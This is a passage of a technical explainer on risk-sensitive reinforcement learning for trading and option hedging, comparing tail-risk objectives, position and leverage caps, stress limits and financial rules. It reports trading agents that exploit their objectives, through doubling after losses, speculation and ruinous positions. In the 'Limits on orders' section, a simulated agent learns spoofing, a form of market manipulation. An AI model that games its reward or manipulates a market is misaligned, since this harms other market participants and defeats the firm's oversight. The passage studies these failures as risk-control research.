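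Hu and colleagues tested this method and a second one, RLOP, on options on two exchange-traded funds in early 2020 and spring 2025. They say RLOP aims for a low probability of loss, but its stated reward penalizes the absolute or squared gap between the final portfolio and the option's payout, so it treats surpluses and shortfalls alike. They made eight comparisons with three standard pricing models, using options about 28 days from expiry. RLOP lost money least often in six of the comparisons. In five, one of the two learned methods had the lowest average loss across the worst 5% of cases.

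The hedges often ranked differently on how frequently they lost money and on the size of their tail losses. In one 2025 comparison on the S&P 500 fund, RLOP had the fewest losses, but the hedge from a model with price jumps had the smallest tail losses. The results for the 2020 crash cover only 23 trading days, so the "worst 5%" is little more than the single worst day.

### Log-wealth rewards

Another option is to reward the growth of the account on a logarithmic scale. If *W<sub>t</sub>* is the value of the account at step *t*, the reward is

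$$r_t=\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}$$

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final balance to the starting balance. Any standard training algorithm can use them if the agent observes the size of its account. If the risk-free rate is zero, the manipulation-proof performance measure approaches the average reward per year as its risk-aversion setting ρ approaches 1.

The logarithm of the account's value falls faster as the account approaches zero. A gain of 1 dollar in a 400-dollar account earns a reward of about 0.0025.

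| Share of the account lost in a day | Reward | Days of 0.25% gains needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.11 | 42 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 278 |
| 90% | −2.30 | 922 |
| 99% | −4.61 | 1,844 |
| 100% | −∞ | No number is enough |

Any chance of losing everything makes the average reward minus infinity. In a 400-dollar account, 0.8 units of the trade would lose everything on a bad day, so the agent has to trade less than that. The best size calculated earlier, about 0.4 units, still loses half the account on a bad day, so this objective rules out ruin but allows very large losses.

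A computer can't train on an infinite reward, so developers may replace it with a large negative number, and this can bring the original problem back. Suppose they set the reward for ruin to −10. On a single day, the average reward for a position large enough to bankrupt the account is

$$0.999\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{k}{400}\right)-0.001\times10$$

Positions above about 4.1 units have a higher average reward than the best safe position. An agent that tries positions of that size can learn to choose ruinous positions over safe ones, as it can with a capped bankruptcy penalty.

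### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is harder to train on than it looks, because the policy determines which losses are the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev solved this in 2000 by writing it as a minimization:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_q\left\{q+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-q)_+\big]\right\}$$

The term (*L* − *q*)<sub>+</sub> is the part of the loss above *q*, or zero if the loss is below *q*. The expression is smallest when *q* equals the VaR. For the put seller in the first section, who loses 9 dollars with probability 1% and 39 with probability 0.5%, the expression at the 99% level is 28.5 for *q* = 0, 24 for *q* = 9 and 29.5 for *q* = 20. The minimum, 24, is the CVaR.

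Training can therefore adjust *q* and the policy together. It raises *q* if more than a share 1 − α of losses exceed it and lowers *q* if fewer do. With *N* episodes, the gradient for the policy is

$$\frac{1}{N(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i-q)_+\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{actions in episode }i)$$

and training moves θ in the opposite direction, so that actions followed by very large losses become less probable. If the simulator is differentiable, developers can instead calculate directly how each loss would change with θ. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained their comparison policy this way.

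#### Discarded episodes

Episodes with losses below *q*, about 99 in 100 at the 99% level, contribute nothing to the policy update. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) used batches of 2,000 at the 99.8% level, where the ordinary estimate of CVaR relies on four observations.

The discarded episodes can include the ones the agent most needs to learn from. Suppose a crash occurs in 100 of 1,000 episodes. In 98 of these the agent has no hedge and loses 500 dollars, and in the other two it happened to buy one and loses only 100. At the 95% level, the worst 50 episodes are all unhedged crashes, so the VaR is 500. (*L* − *q*)<sub>+</sub> is then zero in every episode, so the update contains no evidence that the hedge worked and the policy doesn't change.

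*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) credits Greenberg and colleagues (2022) with naming CVaR's neglect of good outcomes "blindness to success". Direct differentiation reduces the problem if the agent can vary the size of its hedge, because the calculation then shows how a slightly larger hedge would have changed each tail loss. It doesn't help with a yes-or-no choice like the one in this example.

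#### Position size

Minimizing CVaR also leads an agent that can choose its position size to hold either none of a trade or as much as possible, because ten units have ten times the CVaR of one. At the 95% level, the one-in-1,000 trade has a positive CVaR, so the agent avoids it. Below a level of about 50%, the trade's CVaR is negative, so the agent takes as much as it can, much like the hedging agents that speculated at low levels. Using a weighted sum of average profit and CVaR leads to the same all-or-nothing choice. At the 99% level, the agent would take the trade without limit if CVaR had less than about 1% of the total weight, and otherwise not at all.

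### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning, which usually estimates quantiles of the total profit after each action, avoids discarding most episodes. To update the quantile at level τ, the agent takes a sampled outcome *z*, made up of the latest reward plus an estimate of what will follow, and compares it with the current estimate *q*<sub>τ</sub>:

$$q_\tau\leftarrow q_\tau+\eta\,\big(\tau-\mathbb{1}_{\{z<q_\tau\}}\big)$$

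where η is the step size. For the 1% quantile, an outcome above the estimate raises it by 0.01η and an outcome below lowers it by 0.99η. The estimate settles where 1% of outcomes are below it. Every episode contributes, and the agent can calculate CVaR by averaging the lowest quantiles.

The step does not depend on how far *z* is from the estimate, so a single huge loss can't destabilize training. But the method can miss rare losses completely. Moghimi and Ku place each quantile in the middle of an equal slice of probability, so the lowest of 100 quantiles is at the 0.5% level. The bad day of the one-in-1,000 trade has a probability of only 0.1%. With enough training, all 100 quantiles therefore settle at a profit of 1 dollar, and the estimated CVaR shows no loss at any level. The agent would need more than 500 quantiles to represent the loss.

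Malekzadeh and colleagues replaced the lowest 5% of the distribution with a fitted curve, which let them draw as many artificial tail outcomes as they wanted for the quantile updates. They tested the method on simulated option hedging in 5,000 scenarios. When volatility was 50% and the objective was 99% CVaR, the method lowered the 99% VaR to 13.00, from 14.58 with ordinary quantile learning. The average loss rose slightly, from 5.25 to 5.35. At volatilities of 10% and 40%, the ordinary method did slightly better.

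The agent fits the curve to its own estimated quantiles rather than to observed losses, so if those quantiles are wrong, the artificial outcomes will be too.

### Spectral risk measures

CVaR gives equal weight to all losses beyond its level and none to the rest. A *spectral risk measure* lets the developer choose the weights:

$$M_\phi(L)=\int_0^1\phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

The weights φ(*u*) add up to 1 and never decrease as losses get worse. Constant weights give the average loss. CVaR uses a weight of zero below α and 1/(1 − α) above it. Other choices rise smoothly and still give good outcomes a small weight, which is one way to address blindness to success.

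Moghimi and Ku train on these measures in two alternating steps. The agent's estimate of the return distribution determines a function *h* that gives extra value to improvements in bad outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximizes the average of *h*(*G*), and the new policy's return distribution determines the next *h*. The agent also has to observe how much it has already earned, since the value of another dollar depends on that amount.

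The CVaR version was tested on simulated trading in an asset whose price tends to return to a fixed level. The objective was the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. The agent did about as well on this measure as an existing agent that reapplied CVaR at every step, and it earned more on average. The asset's price had normally distributed shocks and no jumps, so the test provides little evidence of how the agent would perform in a crash.

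### Time inconsistency and dynamic risk measures

All the CVaR objectives above apply to the total result of an episode. They can be *time inconsistent*, meaning that the best plan at the start of an episode may no longer be the best when the same objective is later applied to the time remaining.

Suppose an agent trades for two months and minimizes the 90% CVaR. In the first month it gains 10 dollars with probability 90% and loses 100 with probability 10%. If it loses, it can make a second trade that gains 60 dollars with probability 90% and loses 440 with probability 10%, for an average profit of 10 dollars.

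| 90% CVaR | Without the second trade | With the second trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both months, measured at the start | 100 | 90 |
| Second month only, measured after the loss | 0 | 440 |

At the start, the agent plans to make the trade because it improves the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, which are exactly those that begin with a loss. Once the loss has happened, an agent applying the same measure to the second month would refuse the trade. The original plan is risk-neutral after a loss because the agent is already in the worst 10%, where only the average counts. An objective based on the final CVaR can therefore encourage an agent to gamble after losing money, as a doubling strategy does.

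After a good start, only extreme losses can still bring the total into the worst 10% of outcomes, so only those losses affect the plan. Moghimi and Ku describe this as the agent becoming more cautious after favorable events.

A *dynamic* risk measure removes the conflict by working backward from the last step:

$$\rho_0\big(L_1+\rho_1(L_2+\dots+\rho_{T-1}(L_T))\big)$$

Each ρ is the CVaR of what remains, given what has happened so far. In the example, the second trade has a CVaR of 440 after a loss, which makes the value at the start 540 instead of 100. The agent refuses the trade at both dates. But the 540-dollar loss has only a 1% probability, so a 90% measure applied twice acts like a 99% measure, and the effect gets stronger with more steps.

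Zhang and Godin compared the two approaches on a simulated task with 252 daily steps. Their agents sold a one-year option on a basket of four US bank stocks and hedged it by trading the stocks. For the dynamic version, one set of networks estimated the VaR at each step and another estimated how far the CVaR exceeded it. Both sets were trained to minimize a *scoring function*, whose average is lowest when both estimates are correct. The table shows results for policies trained at the 95% level, with a logarithmic scoring function for the dynamic one.

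| Objective | Average profit | 95% CVaR, one-year option | 95% CVaR, two-month option |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the final result | 0.22 | 4.16 | 4.63 |
| Dynamic CVaR | −1.11 | 4.89 | 3.58 |

The ordinary CVaR policy did better on the task it was trained for, while the dynamic policy did better over short periods. The dynamic policy's extra caution cost about 1.33 dollars on an option worth about 12 dollars.

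Dynamic risk was also hard to estimate accurately. For the policy in the table, the networks estimated 137, while a slower method based on nested simulations gave 150. With another scoring function, the networks estimated 108 and the slower method gave 154, so the agent trained with a risk estimate about 30% too low.

### Extreme value theory

Training with any of these objectives requires examples of tail losses, which are scarcer at more extreme levels. Importance sampling can produce more such examples, but Davar and colleagues point out that it requires knowing which changes to the simulator make large losses more likely, which may be unclear for a complex portfolio. Another approach uses extreme value theory to estimate the far tail from large but less extreme losses.

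The method relies on a theorem from the 1970s. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

$$P(L-u>y\mid L>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins. At ξ = 0 the tail thins exponentially. A positive ξ gives a fatter tail, and at ξ = 1 or above the average loss is infinite.

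The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold *u* and find the share *p̂* of losses above it.
2. Calculate the average *Ȳ* and variance *S*² of the excesses over *u*.
3. Fit the distribution by matching these two numbers, which gives ξ = ½(1 − *Ȳ*²/*S*²) and σ = *Ȳ*(1 − ξ).
4. Calculate the CVaR. With *s* = *p̂*/(1 − α), and for this way of fitting, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\bar Y\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right)$$

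Suppose a batch contains 2,000 losses, of which 100 are above 20 dollars, and the excesses over that threshold average 10 dollars with a standard deviation of 12. Then ξ is 0.153, *s* is 50 at the 99.9% level, and the estimated CVaR is 83.50 dollars. The ordinary estimate would average the two largest losses, while this one uses all 100 losses above 20 dollars. It is still sensitive to the shape of the tail, because a standard deviation of 15 instead of 12 would raise it to about 101 dollars.

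A low threshold for tail losses provides more data, but the Pareto curve may not fit losses closer to the middle of the distribution. A high threshold leaves too few losses to estimate the curve. Since the threshold has to change as the policy changes, Davar and colleagues chose it automatically by running a goodness-of-fit test at 20 candidate thresholds. If the curve fits at none of them, training uses ordinary CVaR for that update.

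#### The first version

Davar and colleagues believe they were the first to use this method for general reinforcement-learning problems. They estimated the gradient by changing each policy parameter slightly and measuring the effect on the estimated CVaR. This requires a new batch for each parameter, so it works only for very simple policies.

In their financial test, a bank had sold a six-month call option on a stock priced at 1,000 dollars and could buy other, expensive options to protect itself against large price moves. The agent had to learn a single number, the share of the risk to offset. The researchers ran a brute-force search with a million simulated paths for each candidate and found that the best share was about 60%, which gave a 99.9% CVaR of 40.37 dollars.

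In 100 training runs, the new method had much smaller errors than ordinary CVaR training in both the share and the estimated risk. Its advantage was larger with batches of 1,000 paths than with 10,000. Neither method converged on the correct answer, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

#### Extension to neural networks

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed the restriction to simple policies. They hold the threshold fixed during each update and use automatic differentiation, the standard technique for training neural networks, to trace each adjustable number's effect through the losses, the fitted curve and the CVaR formula in a single calculation. They prove that this gives the exact gradient of the estimate as long as small changes to the policy don't move any loss across the threshold. They also prove that the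 estimate approaches the true CVaR as data accumulate if losses above the threshold exactly follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which passing the goodness-of-fit test does not establish.

Training with this formula can favor slightly larger moderate losses, because they make the tail look thinner and so lower the estimated CVaR. In the example with 100 excesses, increasing a loss from 20 to 21 dollars lowers the estimate by about 7 cents, while increasing one from 70 to 71 dollars raises it by about 21 cents. This follows from the arithmetic, and the experiments do not show whether it affects the policies in practice.

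#### A test on extreme paths

In the main experiment, each agent had sold a call option with a strike of 140 dollars on a stock that started at 100. It adjusted its holding of the stock once a day for 63 days. The stock followed a *jump-diffusion*, a process that combines small continuous movements with occasional jumps. Volatility was 20% a year, and jumps came on average once every ten years. A typical jump raised the price by about 49%, which can cause a large loss for someone who has sold a call.

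Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two neural networks to minimize the 99.9% CVaR of the final loss. One used the ordinary estimate of CVaR and the other used an estimate based on extreme value theory. Everything else was the same, including the training paths and a limit on leverage that prevented doubling strategies.

They tested both policies on 100,000 new paths from the simulator. For a second test, they kept simulating until they had 3,000 paths on which the option's payout was in the top 0.1%. The table shows the hedging error, which is the loss after hedging, so a negative number is a profit.

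| Hedging error | Ordinary CVaR | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| **100,000 ordinary paths** | | |
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| **3,000 extreme paths** | | |
| Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 70th percentile | 27.12 | 17.50 |
| 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

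The two policies look almost the same on ordinary paths, but on the extreme paths the one trained with extreme value theory lost 43% less on average. Comparing average results would not have revealed this, because a difference of $7.46 on one path in 1,000 changes the overall mean by less than a cent.

The difference persisted when the researchers trained new pairs of policies on 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths, although neither method improved steadily with more paths. In a separate comparison of four training runs, the new method reduced the CVaR faster during roughly the first 15 passes through the data and varied less between runs. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar CVaRs.

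Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the results on extreme paths do not imply an equal reduction in risk under the original market distribution. They selected these paths by the option's payout, and a policy's worst losses may come on other paths. For instance, a policy that holds more stock is better protected against an upward jump but loses more if the price falls. This could explain why two policies can have similar overall CVaRs but very different losses on the selected paths.

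The extreme paths also came from the simulator that produced the training data. About 2.5% of its paths contain a jump, so a training set of 400,000 paths has roughly 10,000 examples. The experiment is good evidence that extreme value theory can make better use of rare events in the training data. It does not test a new kind of event, such as a crash in a market where the agent has seen only upward jumps.

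### What these objectives cost

Protection against large losses usually reduces average profit, but the amount varies widely. Zhang and Godin's dynamic policy gave up about 11% of the option's value compared with the policy trained on the CVaR of the final result. In Pérez Mendoza and Godin's experiment, the better-protected policy had the same average profit as the other one. Both policies there were trained on tail objectives, so the experiment does not show what either gave up compared with a policy trained on average profit.

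To have 100 observations in the worst 0.1%, a developer needs 100,000 episodes. If each episode were one trading day, that would be about 400 years of history. Training on CVaR at such levels therefore depends on a simulator, and the results depend on how accurately it models rare large losses. Extreme value theory reduces the number of episodes needed, but it requires assuming that the largest losses follow the same pattern as moderately large ones.

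This assumption fails for the one-in-1,000 trade, because its ordinary losses contain no information about the size of the crash. Suppose ordinary profits average 1 dollar with a standard deviation of 1 dollar, and the sample contains no bad day. Extrapolating from the worst 5% of days in the sample gives a 99.9% CVaR of less than 3 dollars, but the true figure is about 500 dollars.

**Choice of level.** A higher level focuses on worse losses but leaves fewer of them to learn from. Zhang and Godin compensated by using more simulated paths at higher levels, 100 times their base number at 99%. Even so, their policy trained on the 99% CVaR of the final result did worse on that very measure than policies trained at lower levels:

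| Level used in training | 99% CVaR in the test |
|---|---|
| 92.5% | 5.29 |
| 95% | 5.26 |
| 97.5% | 5.36 |
| 99% | 9.42 |

A developer who wants protection at the 99% level may get more of it by training at 95%, possibly in part because training at 99% has too few tail samples to be stable. The developer should therefore test policies trained at several levels.

If the data contain no bad day and the trade earns exactly 1 dollar every day, every objective in this section favors a larger position. The variance is zero, the logarithm of wealth always rises, and the CVaR is −1 dollar per unit at every level. Fitting a Pareto curve is also impossible because the data have no tail.

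Developers can add the missing event to the simulator, but the result can depend heavily on the probability they assign it. If they assume a bad day comes once in 10,000 days instead of once in 1,000, the trade's 95% CVaR falls from 9.02 dollars per unit to 0.002. If the assumed probability is any lower, the CVaR turns negative, and the agent takes as many units as it can, each of which can still lose 500 dollars.

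## Limits on positions and orders that do not depend on the reward

Every objective in the previous section needs data or assumptions about how often the large loss happens. A position limit needs only the size of the loss. Say the owner of the 400-dollar account decides that one bad day may cost at most 10% of the capital, or 40 dollars. The one-in-1,000 trade loses 500 dollars per unit, so the largest allowed position is

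$$k_{\max}=\frac{0.10\times400}{500}=0.08$$

This is 8% of the original one-unit position, whether the bad day comes once in 1,000 days or once in 10,000, and whether or not the training data include such a day.

Average profit still rises with every unit, so an agent trained on it will hold 0.08 units all the time. The limit therefore sets the position size, and a firm should choose it assuming the agent will always use all of it. In this example, the limit reduces average profit from about 125 dollars a year to about 10.

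The limit depends on an accurate estimate of the loss. If a bad day actually costs 1,500 dollars per unit, a position of 0.08 units loses 120 dollars, or 30% of the capital. Bad days can also cluster. Even at the estimated loss, five in a row would cost half the account if the position stayed the same, or 41% if the agent recalculated the position each day from the remaining capital.

### Leverage caps inside the network

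A developer can check each trade after the network has chosen it, or build the limit into the network's output. François and colleagues took the second approach in the experiment where some hedging agents turned to speculation. The last step of their network is

$$f(Z,t)=\min\left(Z,\ \frac{V_t+B}{S_t}\right)$$

Here *Z* is the number of shares the network would otherwise hold, *V<sub>t</sub>* is the value of the hedging portfolio, *S<sub>t</sub>* is the share price, and *B* is the most the agent may borrow, which was 100 dollars.

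This cap is mainly meant to prevent doubling. For example, an agent with 3.16 dollars that buys half a share at 100 dollars owes about 47 dollars. If the price falls to 90, it can double its position to one share and owe about 92 dollars. If the price then falls to 80, doubling again would raise its debt to about 172 dollars, so the cap stops the agent at 1.10 shares.

*Enhancing Deep Hedging of Options with Implied Volatility Surface Feedback Information* (2024) compares agents with and without the cap. Both agents sold a three-month call option worth 3.89 dollars on average and were trained to minimize the 95% CVaR of the final loss. The table shows results on 100,000 simulated paths.

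| Measure | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.440 | 0.715 |
| 95% CVaR | 1.294 | 1.242 |
| 99% CVaR | 2.502 | 2.622 |
| Average squared error | 1.205 | 14.650 |
| Average squared error, losses only | 0.241 | 0.327 |

The agent without the cap earned more and did slightly better on the measure it had trained on, but it did about 5% worse at the 99% level. A developer who looked only at the first two results would remove the cap.

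The paper concludes that the uncapped agent suffers very large losses, but these averages give only modest support for that, because almost all of the agent's extra squared error came from gains. The clearer evidence is a simulated path on which the agent kept buying shares as its portfolio lost value.

The cap limits borrowing but not short positions, because selling shares short brings in cash. It also doesn't prevent speculation, since the speculating agents in the experiment by François and colleagues obeyed it throughout.

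Other researchers have built different limits into their networks:

- **Total leverage.** *Neural Network Approach to Portfolio Optimization with Leverage Constraints* (2023) uses a final function that keeps leverage below a chosen maximum whatever values the network's adjustable numbers take. Developers can then use ordinary training methods, with no separate procedure to enforce the limit.
- **Size of each trade.** *Risk management with machine-learning-based algorithms* (2019) passes the output through the function tanh, which always lies between −1 and 1, and multiplies it by a limit *l*. No trade can then exceed *l*, but the position can still reach 63*l* after 63 trades in the same direction. The limit also slows the agent down when it needs to get out.
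- **Each holding and the whole portfolio.** *Learning to Hedge Swaptions* (2025) covers options on interest-rate swaps. It limits the dollar exposure of each hedging position to a multiple of |*V<sub>t</sub>*| + *B*, and a second constraint controls overall leverage.

The constant *B* in the swaption limit reduces how much the limit changes with the portfolio's value. Without it, the limit would grow after gains and shrink after losses, which would make the agent buy high and sell low. If the portfolio's value fell from 5 dollars to 2.50, the limit would halve without *B*, but with *B* = 100 it falls by only about 2%. Because the formula uses the absolute value of *V<sub>t</sub>*, though, the limit rises again if the portfolio's value drops below zero and keeps falling.

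### Stress-loss limits and option convexity

To enforce a stress-loss limit, the firm revalues the new portfolio under several scenarios before each trade and blocks the trade if the worst loss exceeds a share *c* of the capital *E*:

$$\max_j\left[V(S,\sigma)-V(S'_j,\sigma'_j)\right]\le c\,E$$

For the put with a strike of 90 dollars, the stress loss was 39 dollars when the stock fell from 100 to 50 dollars. A 10% limit on the 400-dollar account allows a stress loss of up to 40 dollars, so the policy can sell one put.

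Simpler limits can allow much larger positions. Many firms convert options into an equivalent number of shares using delta, the option's sensitivity to the stock price. This put has a delta of about 0.16 in absolute terms, so selling one counts as holding about 16 dollars of stock. If the firm caps this *delta-adjusted notional value* at 400 dollars, the agent can hold four shares or sell 24 puts.

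| Stock price | Implied volatility | Loss on 4 shares | Loss on 24 sold puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 39% | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 80% | 40 | 174 |
| 50 | 80% | 200 | 937 |

The two positions are almost equally risky for a 1-dollar move. But as the stock falls, the put's delta rises toward 1, so each further dollar of decline costs the seller more. This curvature is called *convexity*, and a limit based on today's delta does not account for it. The 24 puts satisfy the limit but can lose more than twice the account's value. An agent trained on profit would choose them, because they bring in 24 dollars a month and the data may contain no crash.

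A limit on *net* notional value is even weaker against sellers of straddles. A sold call has the opposite delta to a sold put, so the two deltas largely cancel. The limit therefore doesn't stop the agent from selling any number of pairs, although a large price move in either direction would cause a heavy loss.

A stress-loss limit can also miss large losses. If the only scenario is a fall to 80 dollars at expiry, sold puts with a strike of 80 show no loss, yet each pays out 30 dollars if the stock falls to 50. The firm needs scenarios of several sizes, in both directions, and both before and at expiry. Otherwise training will tend to push the agent's risk into the moves the firm left out.

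### Purchased protection

A firm can also limit its loss by buying a put with a strike of 70 dollars for each put it sells with a strike of 90 dollars and the same expiry date. If the stock falls below 70 dollars, gains on the put it bought offset any further losses on the put it sold. The figures in the table use an assumed cost of 10 cents for this protection.

| Stock price at expiry | One sold put | With the bought put |
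|---|---|---|
| 90 or higher | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| 80 | −9.00 | −9.10 |
| 50 | −39.00 | −19.10 |
| 0 | −89.00 | −19.10 |

The account can now sell two protected puts, because together they can lose at most $38.20, however far the stock falls. No stress scenario is needed to find this maximum.

With the probabilities used earlier, including a 0.5% chance that the stock ends at 50, protection is worth exactly 10 cents on average. At that price, average profit is 70 cents a month with or without it. Training on average profit therefore neither encourages nor discourages buying protection at 10 cents, and it teaches the agent not to buy at any higher price. If the training data contain no crash, protection only reduces profit in those data. To keep the protection, the firm has to make buying it a fixed rule.

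Protection can also fail if the other party is unable to pay in a crisis, or if the bought put expires before the sold one.

### Drawdown stops

A *drawdown* is the fall in an account's value from its highest point. A drawdown stop closes the positions once this fall reaches a set limit. If an account's highest value is 400 dollars and the limit is 10%, the stop takes effect at 360 dollars.

The stop works if losses build up slowly. A policy that loses 10 dollars on a bad day would reach the limit after four bad days in a row, and the firm could shut it down with losses still close to the limit. But a policy with one unit of the one-in-1,000 trade can take the account from 400 dollars to −100 in a single day, so the stop takes effect only after the account is empty.

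Price jumps cause the same problem in real markets. If an agent has sold five puts and the stock opens at 70 dollars after closing at 100, the agent has lost about 101 dollars before it can trade. That is a 25% loss despite the 10% stop, before any price impact from closing the positions.

Even without a jump, a stop that looks only at past losses can act too late. A doubling agent has lost 31 dollars after five losing rounds, which is still within the 40-dollar limit. The sixth bet of 32 dollars would take the total to 63. A better rule adds the stress loss of the proposed position to the current drawdown *D<sub>t</sub>*:

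$$D_t+\text{stress loss}\le D_{\max}$$

This rule blocks the sixth bet, since 31 + 32 is more than 40. It also blocks the one-unit trade on the first day, before any loss has occurred.

### Tail-Safe

Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, combines a tail-sensitive training objective with explicit limits. The agent hedges a portfolio exposed to the S&P 500 and the VIX. Each decision has three steps:

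1. A neural network trained on CVaR proposes a trade.
2. A small optimization problem finds the trade closest to the proposal that satisfies all the limits.
3. The system carries out that trade and records which limits changed it.

During training, the agent uses importance sampling to draw the worst outcomes more often. The objective initially covers roughly the worst 10% of outcomes and gradually narrows to the worst 2.5%. The agent also trains with the limits active, so it learns from the trades that the system actually makes.

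The optimization problem in the second step is

$$\min_{u,\ \zeta\ge0}\ \tfrac12(u-u^{\text{nom}})^{\top}H(u-u^{\text{nom}})+c^{\top}u+\rho\lVert\zeta\rVert_1$$

where *u*<sup>nom</sup> is the proposed trade and *u* is the final one. The first term penalizes changes to the proposal, with *H* setting how much each kind of change matters. The second accounts for trading costs. The third is a heavy penalty for breaking certain limits, and ζ measures by how much the trade breaks them.

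The final trade must not be too large or differ too much from the previous trade, and it must keep exposure within a band around a target. It must also agree in direction with a set of signals, such as the sensitivities that traders use for hedging.

The remaining constraints are *control barrier functions*, which come from engineering. Each is a function *h* of the current state that is zero or positive when the portfolio is safe. For a leverage limit, *h* is the maximum leverage minus the current leverage. The constraint is

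$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa\,\Delta t)\,h(x_t)$$

so the remaining margin can shrink by at most a fraction κΔ*t* in each step. Say the maximum leverage is 5, the current leverage is 3 and the fraction is one half. The margin of 2 can shrink to 1, so leverage can rise to 4. If the network proposes a trade that would raise it to 6, and no other constraint or cost matters, the system reduces the trade to reach 4. In the next step leverage can rise to 4.5. It can approach 5 but not exceed it.

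Zhang proves that the portfolio stays within these limits under two main conditions. The optimization problem must have a solution with ζ = 0, and each constraint must include a margin large enough to cover any market movement that the model fails to predict. The second condition leaves the same weakness that drawdown stops have, because a price jump larger than the margin can break a limit even if the system has calculated every trade correctly.

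#### Tests in simulated markets

Zhang tested the system in an artificial market with simulated option prices, trading costs and price impact. Compared with a baseline that used only the optimization step, the full system had smaller losses in about the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes and similar results elsewhere. The full system never broke a hard limit when the optimization problem had a solution with ζ = 0. The method guarantees this under the stated conditions, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

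The more informative test replaced the CVaR objective with average profit but kept the limits. The agent still stayed within the limits, but its tail losses were larger than the full system's. This is direct evidence that a learned policy can satisfy explicit limits and still carry more tail risk than necessary. In another test, removing some of the limits' protective features led to larger drawdowns near option expiry and in some stressed markets. The objective and the limits therefore seem to serve different purposes.

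The evidence has important weaknesses. Zhang presents the main results as graphs and the comparisons between versions as arrows, so the size of the improvements is unclear. The simulated stock price also never jumps, so the tests leave out the events most likely to make the limits fail. Zhang acknowledges that the market is synthetic and proposes testing on historical data next.

### Limits on orders

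An agent can also cause harm through orders that never become positions. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained an agent to trade one stock in a simulated market with about 1,000 other traders. The agent could hold only a fixed number of shares, so it could not raise its profit through leverage. Instead, it learned *spoofing*, which US law defines as making bids or offers "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Its buy orders made demand look stronger, which raised the price at which it could sell its shares.

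A position limit does not detect spoofing, because the agent never exceeds it. A limit on the size of single orders may not help either, since each order can look normal even when the sequence is manipulative. Byrd therefore trained a second network to recognize spoofing in sequences of 20 actions. One version reduced the reward for profits that followed suspicious sequences. Another left the reward unchanged and adjusted the probability of each action based on how suspicious the sequence would look afterward. The agent stayed profitable but no longer earned the additional profit from spoofing.

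The detector learned from examples produced by a hand-written spoofing program, so it may miss new forms of manipulation. Byrd notes that the legal definition of spoofing depends on intent and that US guidance excludes merely reckless conduct, so spoofing that an agent learns by accident may not count as a violation.

### Rules for trading firms and banks

Financial rules already require some limits that do not depend on a trading strategy's objective. They apply to algorithms whether people wrote them or training produced them.

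The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear erroneous because of their price or size. The broker generally has to keep direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer's trading agent cannot switch them off. But the broker sets the thresholds. An agent that sells a few puts a month may never place an unusual order, and the protection then depends on how the broker measures the risk of the puts.

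EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their algorithms before use, limit the price, value and volume of orders, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. They must also set market-risk and credit-risk limits that take account of their capital and strategy, and review their systems every year. The stress tests it specifies include running the systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests can show whether software will fail under heavy load, but not how much the firm's positions would lose in a crash.

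**Bank model-risk guidance.** In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance that called for independent experts to challenge a bank's models, for continued monitoring, and for tests under unusual conditions. Zhang still used it as a reference in 2025 and designed Tail-Safe's records to support such reviews. Such guidance can lead a bank to examine a policy's reward and training data, which order checks do not cover, but it does not set a maximum loss.

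**Basel market-risk standard.** The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, decided to replace 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall (CVaR) in banks' own models for trading risk. The change makes a large difference in the earlier comparison between policy A, which loses 10 dollars on 5% of days, and policy B, which holds the one-in-1,000 trade.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
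|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 10 | −1 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 10 | 19 |

Under the old measure B looks safer, and under the new one it looks almost twice as risky. This comparison assumes that the bank's data include the bad day. The standard partly addresses the problem by requiring banks to calibrate the measure to a period of severe stress, chosen from data going back to at least 2007. That helps only if B's loss, or one like it, occurred in those years.

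The Basel standard has legal force in a country only once that country adopts it, and countries have done so at different speeds. In 2025, for example, the EU postponed its version of the market-risk rules for a second time, to January 2027. The standard sets how much capital a bank must hold against its trading risk but does not forbid any position, so a bank with enough capital can still let a policy take on a large exposure.
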